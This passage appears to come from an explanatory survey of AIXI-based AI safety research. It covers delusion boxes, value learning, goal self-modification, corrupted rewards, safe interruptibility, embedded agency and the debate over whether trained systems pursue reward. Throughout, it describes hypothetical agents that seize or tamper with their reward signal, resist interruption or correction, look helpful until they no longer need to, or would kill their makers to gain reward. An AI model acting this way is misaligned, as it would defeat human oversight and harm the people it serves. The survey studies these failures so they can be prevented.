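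In 2016 Jarryd Martin, Everitt and Hutter found another way self-preservation could arise, based on the fact that the weights in the Solomonoff prior can sum to less than 1. If an agent gives probability 0.4 to each of the two percepts that could come next, they interpreted the missing 0.2 as the probability that the agent dies and no percept ever comes again. Death then brings a reward of 0 forever. This is the worst possible outcome if rewards run from 0 to 1, so the agent avoids death, but the best if they run from −1 to 0, so the agent seeks it. A designer might well not expect this, because subtracting 1 from every reward normally makes no difference to an agent's choices.

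### Agents that learn what to value

If the trouble comes from rewarding an agent through a signal it can seize, one response is to drop the signal. Daniel Dewey proposed this in *Learning What to Value* (2011). He argued that a reinforcement learner will alter its environment to obtain reward whether or not it achieves what its designers had in mind. Designers can tie the reward to a task, but a capable enough agent will look for ways to get the reward without the task. Dewey's alternative is uncertain about its own utility function and treats its experience as evidence about which one is right. In slightly simplified notation, it chooses

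$$a_k := \arg\max_{a}\sum_{h} P(h\mid h_{<k},a)\sum_{U} P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

Here $h_{<k}$ is the history so far and $h$ is a complete history up to the end of the agent's life. The outer sum runs over possible futures, weighted by how likely each is after action $a$. The inner sum runs over candidate utility functions $U$, weighted by how plausible each would be given that whole future.

*Value learners & wireheading*, an online essay, shows why the last phrase matters with the example of a drone that must deliver a sandwich to a customer either at home or at work. Suppose the two places are equally likely, the right delivery scores 1, the wrong one scores 0, and phoning the customer subtracts 0.1. Guessing has an expected value of 0.5. Phoning tells the drone where to go, so its expected value under Dewey's formula is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, because the history $h$ in $P(U\mid h)$ includes the customer's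 answer. A drone that scored every future by its present uncertainty would not phone. It would rate either delivery at 0.5 even after hearing the answer, so phoning would be worth only 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

Dewey's agent has no reward signal to seize, but it may still interfere with its evidence. Suppose the customer's home is closer than the office and the designers have told the drone to treat the customer's answer as final. The drone then gains by asking in a way that makes "home" the more likely answer. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when some kinds of value-learning agent face this problem and described an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. His design adds a compensating amount whenever the agent's values change, so that the agent neither gains nor loses from the change itself. Neither proposal specifies where the rule $P(U\mid h)$ should come from, which is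 the harder problem. Dewey's formula includes a place for human values, but the designers still have to supply a way to recognise them.

### Utility computed from a model of the world

Hibbard kept a fixed utility function but applied it to the agent's model of its environment. The agent first learns this model and then computes utility from the model's state, including parts of the environment it cannot see. Hibbard took the idea from how he himself thinks. He cares about his dogs, and when they are out of sight he judges how they are doing from what he believes about them, so deluding himself would make that judgment less accurate.

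To show that this works, he built a tiny world with three bits that change according to a rule. The agent sees two of them and earns 1 whenever its action matches the third, which it has to infer. It can also overwrite the two bits it sees, which serves as its delusion box. The rule has a 99% chance of holding in each cycle, so the agent must keep observing the real bits to notice the exceptions. If it overwrites them, the accuracy of its guesses gradually falls towards chance.

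In Hibbard's second example, a single visible bit keeps its value for four cycles and then takes a new random one, and the agent must predict each next value. An agent that watches the bit is certain three times in four and guesses once, so it averages (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875, compared with 0.5 for an agent that blocks its own view of the bit.

Hibbard says that these are two examples and not a general theorem. The incentive to keep observing also depends on some uncertainty remaining, because an agent with a perfect model of a deterministic world can predict everything without observing it. Designers must also describe what they care about before the agent has learned its model, in terms that will later match something in it. In Hibbard's example, the utility function is 1 when a man called John Smith is healthy. If nothing in the model corresponds to John Smith, the agent fails or keeps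 searching. Hibbard expected this to be manageable for agents designed to act in the physical world, because their designers can make sensible assumptions about what the agents will find.

### When an agent would change its own goals

An agent with a well-chosen goal might still swap it for an easier one. Hibbard proved that his kind of agent would not, provided that it changes itself only for a strict improvement and that the environment cannot read or alter its code. But he showed only that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent's goals alone. Other policies could be equally good by the agent's standards but less acceptable to its designers. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions under which every optimal policy leaves the agent's goals alone.

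Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns reward for legal moves and wins. Because of a bug in the interface, the agent can submit a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1 instead of submitting a move. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the future, and they distinguish three ways of evaluating it. The table assumes that playing on earns an average of 0.6 per move, and that an agent with the new utility function would stop trying and earn 0 under the original one.

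| Type of agent | Standard it applies to the future | Behaviour it predicts after the change | Value of playing on | Value of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Whatever goal it will have by then | Follows the new goal | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Carries on as before | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Follows the new goal | 0.6 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal because it will be satisfied afterwards. The ignorant agent doesn't foresee that a new goal will alter its behaviour, so it is indifferent to the change and may make it by accident. Only the realistic agent foresees that, with a new goal, it would do badly by its current one. Everitt and colleagues proved that all optimal policies for this agent are essentially non-modifying. It can still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, as long as its behaviour stays just as good.

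The paper's model lets the agent make any modification at any time, which no real system could do. That makes the safety result stronger, since an agent that refrains when it has unlimited opportunity would also refrain when it has less. The paper also corrects Omohundro's claim that intelligence alone makes an agent protect its goals, because two of the three designs don't. The result doesn't help if the agent's goal was bad to begin with. A realistic agent that values reward will keep valuing reward and will still use the delusion box. It also won't welcome designers' attempts to change its goal later.

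### Corrupted reward channels

All these agents treat the reward they observe as correct. In 2017 Everitt, Victoria Krakovna, Orseau, Hutter and Legg studied agents that know their reward may be wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, every state has a true reward, but the agent observes only a possibly corrupted version of it. A broken sensor, a badly written reward function or the agent's own interference could cause the corruption. The setting has a finite set of states and is much simpler than AIXI's, though four of the five researchers came from the AIXI tradition.

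They began with an impossibility result. Their argument compares a world in which every reward the agent sees is true with one in which each state's true reward is 1 minus what the agent sees. The agent has the same experiences in both, so it must behave the same way, and behavior that does well in the first world does badly in the second. More data or computing power cannot help. They proved that if the corruption can take any form, no agent's worst-case loss can be less than half that of the worst possible policy.

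Progress therefore needs assumptions about the corruption, and they offered two. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent finds out how good a state is only by visiting it, so if the state is corrupted, the agent has no other evidence of its value. If the agent can instead learn about each state from several other states, for instance by watching people or reading stories, and at most $q$ of these sources are corrupt, then $2q+1$ reports are enough for a majority to be right.

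The other remedy is to have the agent pick at random from all the states whose observed reward is high enough, instead of going to the state with the highest observed reward, where a large error is likely. If 1,000 states qualify and at most 10 are corrupt, the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most 1%. The drawback is that the agent often settles for less than the best state.

Hibbard had meanwhile returned to the problem in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, proposing to prevent such corruption with agents that learn models of how they calculate future value. By June 2018, researchers had identified enough of these failures that Everitt and Hutter (2018) sorted them by cause and suggested a remedy for each type.

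### Interrupting an agent without teaching it to resist

People who oversee an AI system will sometimes need to stop it, and these interruptions may affect what a learning system learns. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching is more important, so it earns a larger reward. But it often rains, and then a person has to switch the robot off and carry it in. These interruptions reduce the reward the robot gets for going outside, so it may learn to stay indoors.

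Whether it does depends on a detail of the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how much future reward follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step they move the estimate towards a target. If the step brings reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, where the agent then takes action $a'$, the targets are:

- Q-learning: $r+\gamma\max_{b}Q(s',b)$
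- Sarsa: $r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')$

The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning uses the value of the best available next action, even if the agent takes a different one, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent takes.

Suppose a person interrupts the robot and forces its next action. The reward is 0, the discount is 0.9, the best next action is worth 10, and the forced one is worth 2. Q-learning's target is 0.9 × 10 = 9, the same as without the interruption, while Sarsa's is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Sarsa therefore assigns a lower value to the action that preceded the interruption, and over time it learns to avoid places where people intervene. Q-learning doesn't learn to avoid them, as long as the interruptions leave it enough freedom to keep exploring. Orseau and Armstrong also showed how to fix Sarsa by computing its target from the action the agent would have chosen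 without the interruption.

They then showed that the problem need not return in an agent with unlimited intelligence. They adapted an ideal agent that explores more than AIXI does, and proved that it can be safely interruptible in any deterministic computable environment. In the long run, it acts as well as it would have if nobody had ever interrupted it. The probability of interruption can even approach 1, as long as it rises slowly enough for the agent to keep learning.

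Q-learning is safe in this way because it values each state as though nobody will intervene, much as the ignorant chess player expects to carry on as before after a rewrite. The overseers want this ignorance here, although it was a defect in the chess example. It still has a similar drawback, because an agent that gives no weight to interruptions doesn't learn to fight them but also has no reason to keep its off switch working.

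### Pessimistic agents

In the first section's example, AIXI preferred action A to the safer action B because A's average reward was higher. Michael Cohen and Hutter changed that rule in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent collects its most probable hypotheses until their combined probability passes a threshold, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across that set.

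The threshold sets how pessimistic the agent is. In the example, the more probable of the two environments has probability 0.8. If the threshold is 0.7, the set contains only that environment, and the agent picks A, as AIXI does. If the threshold is 0.9, the set includes both environments. The worst case is then 0 for A and 0.5 for B, so the agent picks B.

Pessimism alone would make the agent avoid trying anything new, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor, either a human or an existing policy that people trust. The agent hands over control when it expects the mentor to do better than its own worst case. In the example, it would defer instead of taking B if it expected the mentor to earn 0.7. It defers mostly while its hypotheses still make different predictions about what its own actions would do.

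Cohen and Hutter proved that this agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, while the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. They also proved that, for any small probability $\delta$, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with probability at least $1-\delta$, never cause an event of a kind that has not happened before. This guarantee matters because most accounts of AI catastrophe involve something unprecedented, and it doesn't require the designers to list the disasters they fear.

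The approach has considerable drawbacks. The agent needs a competent mentor, especially early on, and is not guaranteed to do better than the mentor. A more pessimistic agent gives up more opportunities. The safety guarantee also doesn't cover repeats of harms that have already occurred, including any the mentor caused. Like AIXI, the agent is an idealisation that nobody can run in full, and the proof assumes that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter argue that acting cautiously in a dangerous world is hard even with unlimited computing power, so it is worth solving the problem in that setting first.

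### The right level of detail

In his 2026 essay, Wyeth makes a more general case for the theory. He thinks every approach to AI safety makes an assumption, often unstated, about which parts of a system its designers can see and change. He calls this the access level, and it limits the remedies that researchers can express.

Wyeth thinks some approaches study AI systems in too much detail. Singular learning theory, for instance, studies the fine structure of a neural network as it learns, in the hope of controlling how it generalises. He worries that researchers could understand that structure and still not know which generalisation to select. Debate, in which two strong AI systems argue so that a weaker judge can find the truth, is a more abstract approach. It specifies incentives but does not address what a system does when training has taught it the wrong lesson.

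Universal AI describes a planner that pursues a goal using a learned predictive model, and it treats the inside of that model as mostly opaque. Wyeth argues that this picture has turned out to be fairly accurate. Pretrained neural networks are close to black-box predictors, they give their predictions as explicit probabilities, and developers then train them further with rewards. He doubts that anyone will be able to find a clean representation of human values inside such a network. He finds it more plausible that future methods will give engineers a usable predictive model, an agent that optimizes only for the near future, or one that becomes cautious when its situation is ambiguous. Cohen and Hutter's agent is designed to be cautious in this way, and an engineer could try a rough version by training several models and checking where they disagree.

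Wyeth concedes that the theory may overstate how much of a system its designers can access, because reinforcement learning produces a policy that acts without displaying any explicit plan. Critics also doubt that trained systems pursue reward at all. In a reply to one critic, Wyeth says that thinking in terms of AIXI has led him to work less on alignment and more on control. Theorems about AIXI will hold for real systems only in the limit, at best, and he thinks the remaining error could be large enough to ruin an attempt to give a machine exactly the right values. The closest he has to a plan is a system that keeps asking people what they want and does little damage in the meantime.

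## The view that AIXI wrongly places the agent outside the world

Researchers who studied delusion boxes and corrupted rewards treated AIXI as a fair model of a very capable agent and asked which goals it could safely have. Yudkowsky and several colleagues at MIRI thought the model itself was wrong. AIXI's environment can affect it only by sending it percepts, but any machine people build will be a physical object that the world can heat, damage, copy or rewrite without going through its sensors.

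Critics who say AIXI wrongly places the agent outside the world would still object to it if computing power were unlimited. Rob Bensinger, a writer who worked with MIRI, says in *The Problem with AIXI* that Solomonoff's method looks unsuitable as a foundation for AI "not because it's an uncomputable idealization, but because it's Cartesian," meaning that it treats the agent as separate from the world. If he is right, better approximations to AIXI will have the same fault.

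### The anvil argument

The best-known version of the objection comes from a blog comment, which the Alignment Forum wiki entry *Anvil Problem* dates to 15 March 2008. Someone had claimed that with enough computing time one could build a working AI from AIXItl, the bounded version of AIXI. Yudkowsky replied that both agents would eventually drop an anvil on themselves "just to see what happens", since some hypothesis would imply that doing so brings reward.

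His reason is that AIXI's formula assumes the agent will still be there to choose the best available action at every future cycle. The Alignment Forum entry notes that the formula assumes this even when the agent's hardware will predictably be in pieces by then. AIXI can predict in detail what its camera will show as the anvil falls, but it cannot represent the anvil changing how it chooses.

A small calculation shows how this could go wrong. Suppose someone has somehow built AIXI, and two programs fit everything it has seen, one in which its percepts continue after the anvil lands and one in which they stop. The program that stops them needs an extra instruction, which might take 10 bits, roughly enough to specify one of the first 1,024 cycles. Its weight is therefore $2^{-10}$ times the other's, so AIXI initially puts the odds of death at 1 to 1,024.

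Experience can't improve those odds, because the two programs make the same predictions until the anvil lands, when it is too late for the agent to learn from the result.

Whether AIXI drops the anvil depends on how much future reward it has to lose. Suppose it expects a total future reward of 500 if it leaves the anvil alone, and 501 if it drops the anvil and survives. With a 1 in 1,025 chance of death, dropping it is worth 501 × 1,024/1,025, or about 500.5, so AIXI drops it. If the rewards are 5,000 and 5,001, dropping it is worth about 4,996, so AIXI leaves it alone. But if stopping takes 20 extra bits to describe, the odds of death fall to about one in a million, and AIXI would drop the anvil in both cases.

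Bensinger thinks the odds would be very poor, because an agent whose percepts have always continued has never seen anything that a special rule for stopping would help explain. He compares it to a person who keeps getting hurt in strange ways while trying to use a toaster but, however badly they are hurt, doesn't conclude that making toast will end the universe.

### Whether training could teach caution

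One of the specialists who replied anonymously to Bensinger suggested teaching AIXI to avoid danger the way adults teach children to stay away from cliffs, without first giving it a correct theory of death. The trainers would give AIXI very low rewards whenever it began to do something dangerous. The specialist also saw no real difference between percepts that stop and percepts that stay black forever with the worst possible reward, and AIXI can represent the latter.

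Most of *The Problem with AIXI* is a dialogue about proposals of this kind between "Rob", who speaks for Bensinger and Yudkowsky, and "Xia", an invented defender of AIXI. Xia suggests lowering the reward a little as AIXI starts to lift the anvil. Rob has several objections:

- AIXI would learn what its trainers consider deadly. If it expected them to overlook an exotic threat, it would expect no punishment and would have no reason to avoid it.
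- The punishments are small and temporary, so a large enough prize at the bottom of a cliff could still be worth jumping for.
- AIXI would notice that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button, and would have reason to test what happens when nobody is watching.

Training also works less well when the job itself is dangerous. Trainers can teach a laboratory robot to avoid cliffs altogether, but a robot that rescues climbers has to work near the edge, where its first serious mistake may destroy it.

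Xia proposes changing the hypotheses instead, by adding a "death" symbol or allowing programs to halt. Rob answers that AIXI could then consider death but would still find it unlikely, because a program that uses the new symbol is longer than one that doesn't, which is the 10-bit problem again. Xia also suggests starting AIXI in a simulated hell so that it will fear going back. Rob doubts that such a large false belief would affect only the behaviour it was meant to correct.

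### Death as missing probability

AIXI may already have a way to represent death, because the missing probability described in the previous section can be read as a chance of dying. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that a reward maximiser treats this missing probability exactly as it would treat a permanent state with a reward of 0. The agent does not need an explicit concept of death to plan around it.

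This weakens Bensinger's claim that death is missing from AIXI's hypotheses, though that depends on the definition of AIXI. Hutter's original value formula did not allow for death, but Wyeth points out that the later, step-by-step formula does, so descriptions of AIXI as certain of its own survival may be out of date.

But AIXI becomes more confident of surviving the longer it lives, however dangerous its world is. Suppose it starts out undecided between a world that kills it with a 10% chance in each cycle and a world that is safe. The chance of surviving 44 cycles in the dangerous world is $0.9^{44}$, or about 1%. If AIXI survives that long, it will therefore be about 99% sure that it is in the safe world, even if it has just been lucky.

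Martin and colleagues also give an example in which AIXI keeps assigning a high probability of death to actions it has not taken. In their words, it learns that "it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal." This is roughly the attitude one would want it to have towards anvils, but the example shows only that AIXI can have this attitude in some situations, not that it would have it about anvils.

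Wyeth thinks nobody has argued the anvil problem rigorously. Critics have shown that AIXI isn't guaranteed to learn to protect itself, but they haven't proved that it would destroy itself. He expects a good approximation of AIXI to learn a great deal about its own hardware. It might even work out that this hardware is maximising its reward, which would give it a reason to defend the hardware. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* similarly notes that researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that the most direct way of embedding AIXI would fail.

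### Values, upgrades and equals

Immortalism, the failure to foresee death, is one of three symptoms that Bensinger lists. Another is what he calls preference solipsism, which means that AIXI values only its own inputs. The delusion box had already shown that this can lead an agent to tamper with its inputs. Bensinger adds that AIXI's hypotheses are about what will reach its sensors, so the outside world matters to it only as a way of predicting and controlling those inputs. He notes that an agent which seizes its reward is making no mistake by its own standards, and that this is a problem for the people who wanted it to do something else.

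The remaining symptom is that AIXI can't understand self-improvement. AIXI proper doesn't need to improve, since it already plans perfectly, but a physical approximation could benefit from a faster processor. It might learn that a new motor makes its arm quicker, because the effect shows up in its percepts. A new processor would improve its later choices, but the agent assumes those choices will be the best ones anyway, so it assigns the upgrade no value. Its engineers could reward it for upgrades, but Rob points out that this would teach it which upgrades please engineers.

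AIXI also can't fully model its equals, since its hypotheses leave out any world that contains another AIXI (see the first section). AIXItl has a similar difficulty because it is longer than the longest program it considers.

This limitation makes the anvil problem worse. People avoid death without having experienced it, largely because they have seen what happens to others and know they are similar to those people. Two identical AIXI robots could not reason this way. If an anvil crushed one, the other could predict that the broken robot would stop moving, but could not conclude that its own thinking depended on the same kind of hardware.

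Xia reasonably answers that AIXI considers every computable hypothesis, and a human brain is presumably computable, so one of those hypotheses must reproduce Bensinger's reasoning. If that reasoning predicts better, AIXI should come to rely on it. Rob replies that AIXI ranks programs by how well they have predicted its percepts so far. For every program that predicts the danger, a simpler one can make the same predictions until the anvil falls and then predict that percepts will continue as usual. AIXI would therefore stop relying on the program that predicts the danger just when it needed that prediction. The argument is plausible, but Bensinger doesn't prove that the simpler program always exists.

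He proposes giving the agent "bridge hypotheses", uncertain beliefs about how physical events in the world produce its experiences. AIXI instead has a single fixed rule that its experience is whatever the environment program prints. An agent with bridge hypotheses could look for a simple universe that contains something like itself, then consider what an anvil would do to that thing. Xia objects that this is too vague to test and might turn out to have worse flaws. Rob concedes this but says it doesn't make AIXI any less flawed.

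### A game that AIXItl cannot win

In 2014 Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, made the objection checkable with a game between two robots in Botworld, a simulated grid in which robots carry their own computers. One robot, Rob, has cargo worth $1, and the other, Omega, has cargo worth $100. Omega will swap only if it can see that Rob has committed to the trade. It checks whether the first eight registers, or memory slots, of Rob's computer contain a short program that will drop Rob's cargo on the next turn and do nothing else.

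A few lines of fixed code can meet this condition and win the game. If Rob's computer runs AIXItl, it never wins, however large AIXItl is and however many times it plays. AIXItl controls only what goes into its output register, and the rest of the computer keeps running AIXItl.

The best evidence that the agent's position causes the failure comes from a variation that Soares concedes to his opponents. If AIXItl is outside Botworld and writes Rob's program, it can write one that wins. Its intelligence and computing power are the same in both cases. It fails only inside the game, because there Omega can see AIXItl's code and AIXItl cannot change it.

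Soares added a game that depends on heat, since one in which a player reads the other's memory may seem contrived. If both robots cooperate, each gets 2 points. Rob can instead take 3 and leave Omega with nothing, but has to do a long computation to find out how. Omega has a thermometer and refuses to cooperate if Rob heats up, in which case each gets 1. Rob therefore does best to avoid heavy computation. In Rob's place, AIXItl always gets 1, because it runs through an enormous number of programs in every cycle and can't stop.

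Wyeth finds even this version far-fetched. He compares the register game to a doctor who will treat a patient only if a brain scan shows a particular pattern, a test that most people would also fail. He suggests that a practical version of AIXI could treat some of its own computations as actions and so choose what to think about. That might well bring it up to the human level. It would also give AIXI some control over its own workings, which Soares says it lacks.

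Soares thought the main thing AIXI failed to capture was self-modification. MIRI expected that a dangerous AI might redesign itself many times, and wanted to know how its goals could stay the same throughout. AIXI assumes that it will always be AIXI, so researchers can't use it to study this. Soares still regarded AIXI as a powerful model of general intelligence that could in principle solve problems as different as computer vision and language.

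In the discussion that followed, Soares said that he did not spend much time thinking about AIXI and preferred to build small models of his own. He had written about it partly because other AGI researchers took it seriously and he wanted to be able to work with them. For him, at least, AIXI seems to have been as much a way to communicate with other researchers as a source of ideas.

### Induction and interaction from the inside

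A year later Soares gave AIXI a larger role. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, separated the ideal predictor and the ideal agent from the problems they solve. Solomonoff and Hutter had each introduced the problem by way of its solution, and Soares wrote out exactly what such a predictor or agent has to do. In Solomonoff's induction problem, a predictor $A$ tries to get the highest score on

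$$SI(A)=\sum_{M}2^{-\langle M\rangle}\,S_M(A)$$

where $M$ is a possible environment, $\langle M\rangle$ is its length in bits, and $S_M(A)$ measures how well $A$ predicts each bit that $M$ prints. In Hutter's interaction problem, the agent also acts, and its total reward replaces $S_M(A)$. The result is the Legg–Hutter measure.

Stating either problem requires answering three questions. Soares asked how the answers change when the environment contains the agent and runs it.

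| Question | Solomonoff | Hutter | Agent inside its environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which environments are possible? | Every program that prints bits | Every program that reads actions and prints percepts | Only worlds that contain this agent, but nobody has defined "contain" |
| What counts as success? | Predicting the next bit | Collecting reward | Unclear, since the world can alter the agent and the boundary between them can move |
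| How much weight does each get? | More for shorter programs | More for shorter programs | More for simpler worlds, but nobody knows how to measure this |

Soares shows that limiting the predictor to programs of a reasonable size does not avoid these difficulties. Suppose a predictor considers every program shorter than 20 bits that takes at most 1,000 steps per turn. There are about a million of these, so running them all takes up to a billion steps per turn. Simulating a world that contains the predictor takes at least as many steps as running the predictor, which is far more than 1,000, so the predictor gives zero probability to every world in which it exists.

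This argument is stronger than the anvil argument because it doesn't depend on guesses about what AIXI would come to believe. It also shows that making the agent computable doesn't remove the fault. An agent inside the world has to reason about something larger than itself, so it has to handle logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts it could work out with enough time.

Hutter's problem also fails when an agent's computing affects its environment. Soares describes a box that gives an agent one prize if it asks politely and ten if it cracks a code, but destroys everything if the agent gets too hot. The Legg–Hutter measure can't score this game because it treats an agent as a rule that turns histories into actions. Two agents that take the same actions count as the same agent, even if one does a billion times more computing and overheats.

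He also argued that rewards based on observations can't express most human goals, even if the agent and environment are separate. An agent rewarded for seeing smiling faces could tape a photograph to its camera. The designers would need to score what happens in the world, which raises the problem of ontology identification, or finding the things they care about inside the agent's model. Suppose the goal is to make diamond, defined as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. If the agent's model describes the world in terms of quantum fields, the designers still have to specify which parts of it are carbon atoms. Hibbard's agent faced the same difficulty in finding John Smith.

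### A template for MIRI's research

MIRI built much of its research programme around this way of stating problems. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that researchers should know exactly what problem an advanced AI is meant to solve before they trust one to solve it. They used computer chess as an example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position does not determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer could carry out that search, but the idea of searching a tree made it possible to understand practical chess programs.

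Soares and Fallenstein wanted something similar for general intelligence, and they thought Solomonoff and Hutter had come closest to providing it. In a footnote to their agenda, they describe the Legg–Hutter measure as "the type of formalization we are looking for", but say it makes too many simplifying assumptions. They ask for a version of each problem in which the agent is part of its environment. They call the first of these naturalized induction and list it as an open technical problem alongside ontology identification.

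The same gap appears in other parts of the agenda. AIXI can predict an action's consequences by running each environment program with that action as input. An agent inside a deterministic world will take only one action, so it has to work out what would happen if it took an action it won't take. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with an agent that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. The two will make the same choice, but standard causal reasoning holds the copy's choice fixed and recommends betrayal.

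AIXI's influence on the agenda is clearest in the part on realistic world-models, where both the questions and the form of a good answer come from Solomonoff and Hutter. The work on how an agent can trust a more intelligent successor draws mainly on mathematical logic, and the section on keeping AI systems open to correction starts from Omohundro's argument about self-protection.

### Alexei and Emmy

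Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, also at MIRI, later brought these problems together in an illustrated online series, which became the paper *Embedded Agency* (2019). They introduce two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, and he can hold every possible game in his head. Emmy is playing real life. She is smaller than the world she is trying to understand, has no clear line between herself and the rest of it, and is made of parts that she or something else could change.

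AIXI is a theory of agents like Alexei, who acts on his environment from outside it. Demski and Garrabrant admit to using AIXI as "a bit of a foil", but they also admire it. It makes them feel that they really understand how Alexei works, and they would like to understand Emmy, who is part of her environment, equally well. They divide what is missing from that understanding into four overlapping areas.

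**Decision theory** concerns what it means for Emmy to choose. Suppose she can take a $5 note or a $10 note and wants only money. She knows her own program, and decides by looking for proofs about what each choice would bring. If she could prove the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing," she would take the $5. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false. Emmy can therefore prove that a proof of the statement would make it true, and by Löb's theorem this means she can prove the statement itself. With enough time to search, she finds that proof and takes the $5. AIXI avoids this problem because its actions are inputs to the environment, not facts that it could prove in advance.

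**Embedded world-models** concern how Emmy can represent a world too big to fit in her head. The true world is not among her hypotheses, so the guarantees that make Solomonoff's predictor attractive no longer apply. She may also discover that the things she cares about don't appear in her best theory of physics. This is the problem of ontology identification from the agent's perspective.

**Robust delegation** covers cases where an agent builds a more intelligent successor or improves itself. The first agent decides what to build, but the successor may be clever enough to manipulate the first agent. The same difficulty arises when people build an AI, so this area includes learning human values and keeping the system open to correction.

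**Subsystem alignment** is about conflict inside the agent. An agent that wants to save the world might create a part that only tries to make money, and that part might suggest plans that earn money but ruin the world. Conflict could also arise by accident, because a search over a large enough range of programs may find one that runs its own search for a different goal and has reason to look helpful until it no longer needs to. When this happens in the training of an AI system, it is called inner misalignment. AIXI's definition excludes such conflict, because AIXI evaluates every action directly by expected reward and never delegates the choice.

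## The view that trained systems are not reward maximisers

Critics from machine learning object to AIXI's goal rather than to its position outside the world. AIXI maximises reward by definition. Developers of a neural network use reward during training to adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. What goal the trained system pursues is an open question. If it usually pursues something other than reward, the delusion box and the results that followed it describe an agent that training may never produce.

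### What reward does during training

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, made the best-known case for this view in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He says he believed the opposite even after completing a doctorate on reinforcement learning theory. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and would also reliably choose to get reward without doing the task rather than do the task unrewarded.

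His argument starts from what a training algorithm does with a reward. He later specified that he meant methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a policy directly. In its simplest form, REINFORCE changes the parameters $\theta$ after an action like this:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\alpha$ sets the step size, and $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the system takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The last term is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more likely.

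Suppose a robot trained with REINFORCE is equally likely to pick up a piece of litter or walk past it. It picks the litter up, and a person presses a button that gives a reward of 1. With a step size of 1 and one parameter for each action, the update raises the chance of picking up litter next time from 50% to about 73%. The training algorithm applies the reward as a multiplier in this update after the robot has acted, and the robot need not have any concept of reward. AIXI, by contrast, calculates how much reward each action will bring and chooses accordingly.

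Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", which has no pleasant associations, and then asking why the robot would seize the button. Training has strengthened the robot's tendency to notice litter and put it away, but not any thoughts about the button, because those thoughts never led to a reward. A more intelligent robot might work out what the button does, but it would also foresee that pressing the button would make it care about the button instead of the litter, which is a bad outcome by its present goal. The realistic chess player described earlier refused a new goal for the same reason.

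The robot might still hit the button by accident early in training and learn to do it again. Turner proposes keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the effects of pressing it.

Turner rejects the obvious objection that training, which selects systems for high reward, should produce systems that want it. He thinks this argument proves too much, since evolution selected for organisms that pass on their genes, yet people do not treat that as their overriding goal. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training can't distinguish a robot that wants reward from one that wants to reach red objects.

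Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the most reward. Turner gives the example of value iteration, which repeatedly passes the value of each state back to the states that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, its value would eventually reach the agent's location, and the agent would set off to get it. But the theorems assume that the agent explores every action, and an AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. Turner concludes that practical agents won't explore this way, so the theorems don't apply to them.

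He agrees that AIXI would kill its makers and then seize its reward, unless that reward were something like a constant. He thinks this has no practical relevance, because he knows of no real training method whose results approach AIXI in the limit.

Turner makes a good case that reward-seeking does not follow from the definition of reinforcement learning. His prediction that it won't emerge in practice is less secure. He expected trained agents to value reward to some degree, and he had not yet analysed systems that start out as language models. He has since accepted that these models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could reinforce reasoning about it. *When is reward ever the optimization target* also reports an objection from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who argued that many reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward. The objection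 is most convincing for systems that plan, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero, which searches for moves that lead to a win.

### Why an advanced agent might seize its reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, published the same year (2022). They studied an ideal agent that learns about its goal from what it observes, and found that it can never separate a message about its goal from the thing the message is meant to describe.

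Michael Cohen explained the argument in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview. Imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, correctly reporting how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways:

- **Distal model:** the reward equals the number on the box.
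- **Proximal model:** the reward equals the number the camera sees.

Both models fit everything that has happened so far, but the agent can test them by holding a piece of paper in front of the camera. Suppose the box displays 0.6 and 1 is written on the paper. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent receives 1, so it discards the distal model, which is the one its designers wanted it to believe.

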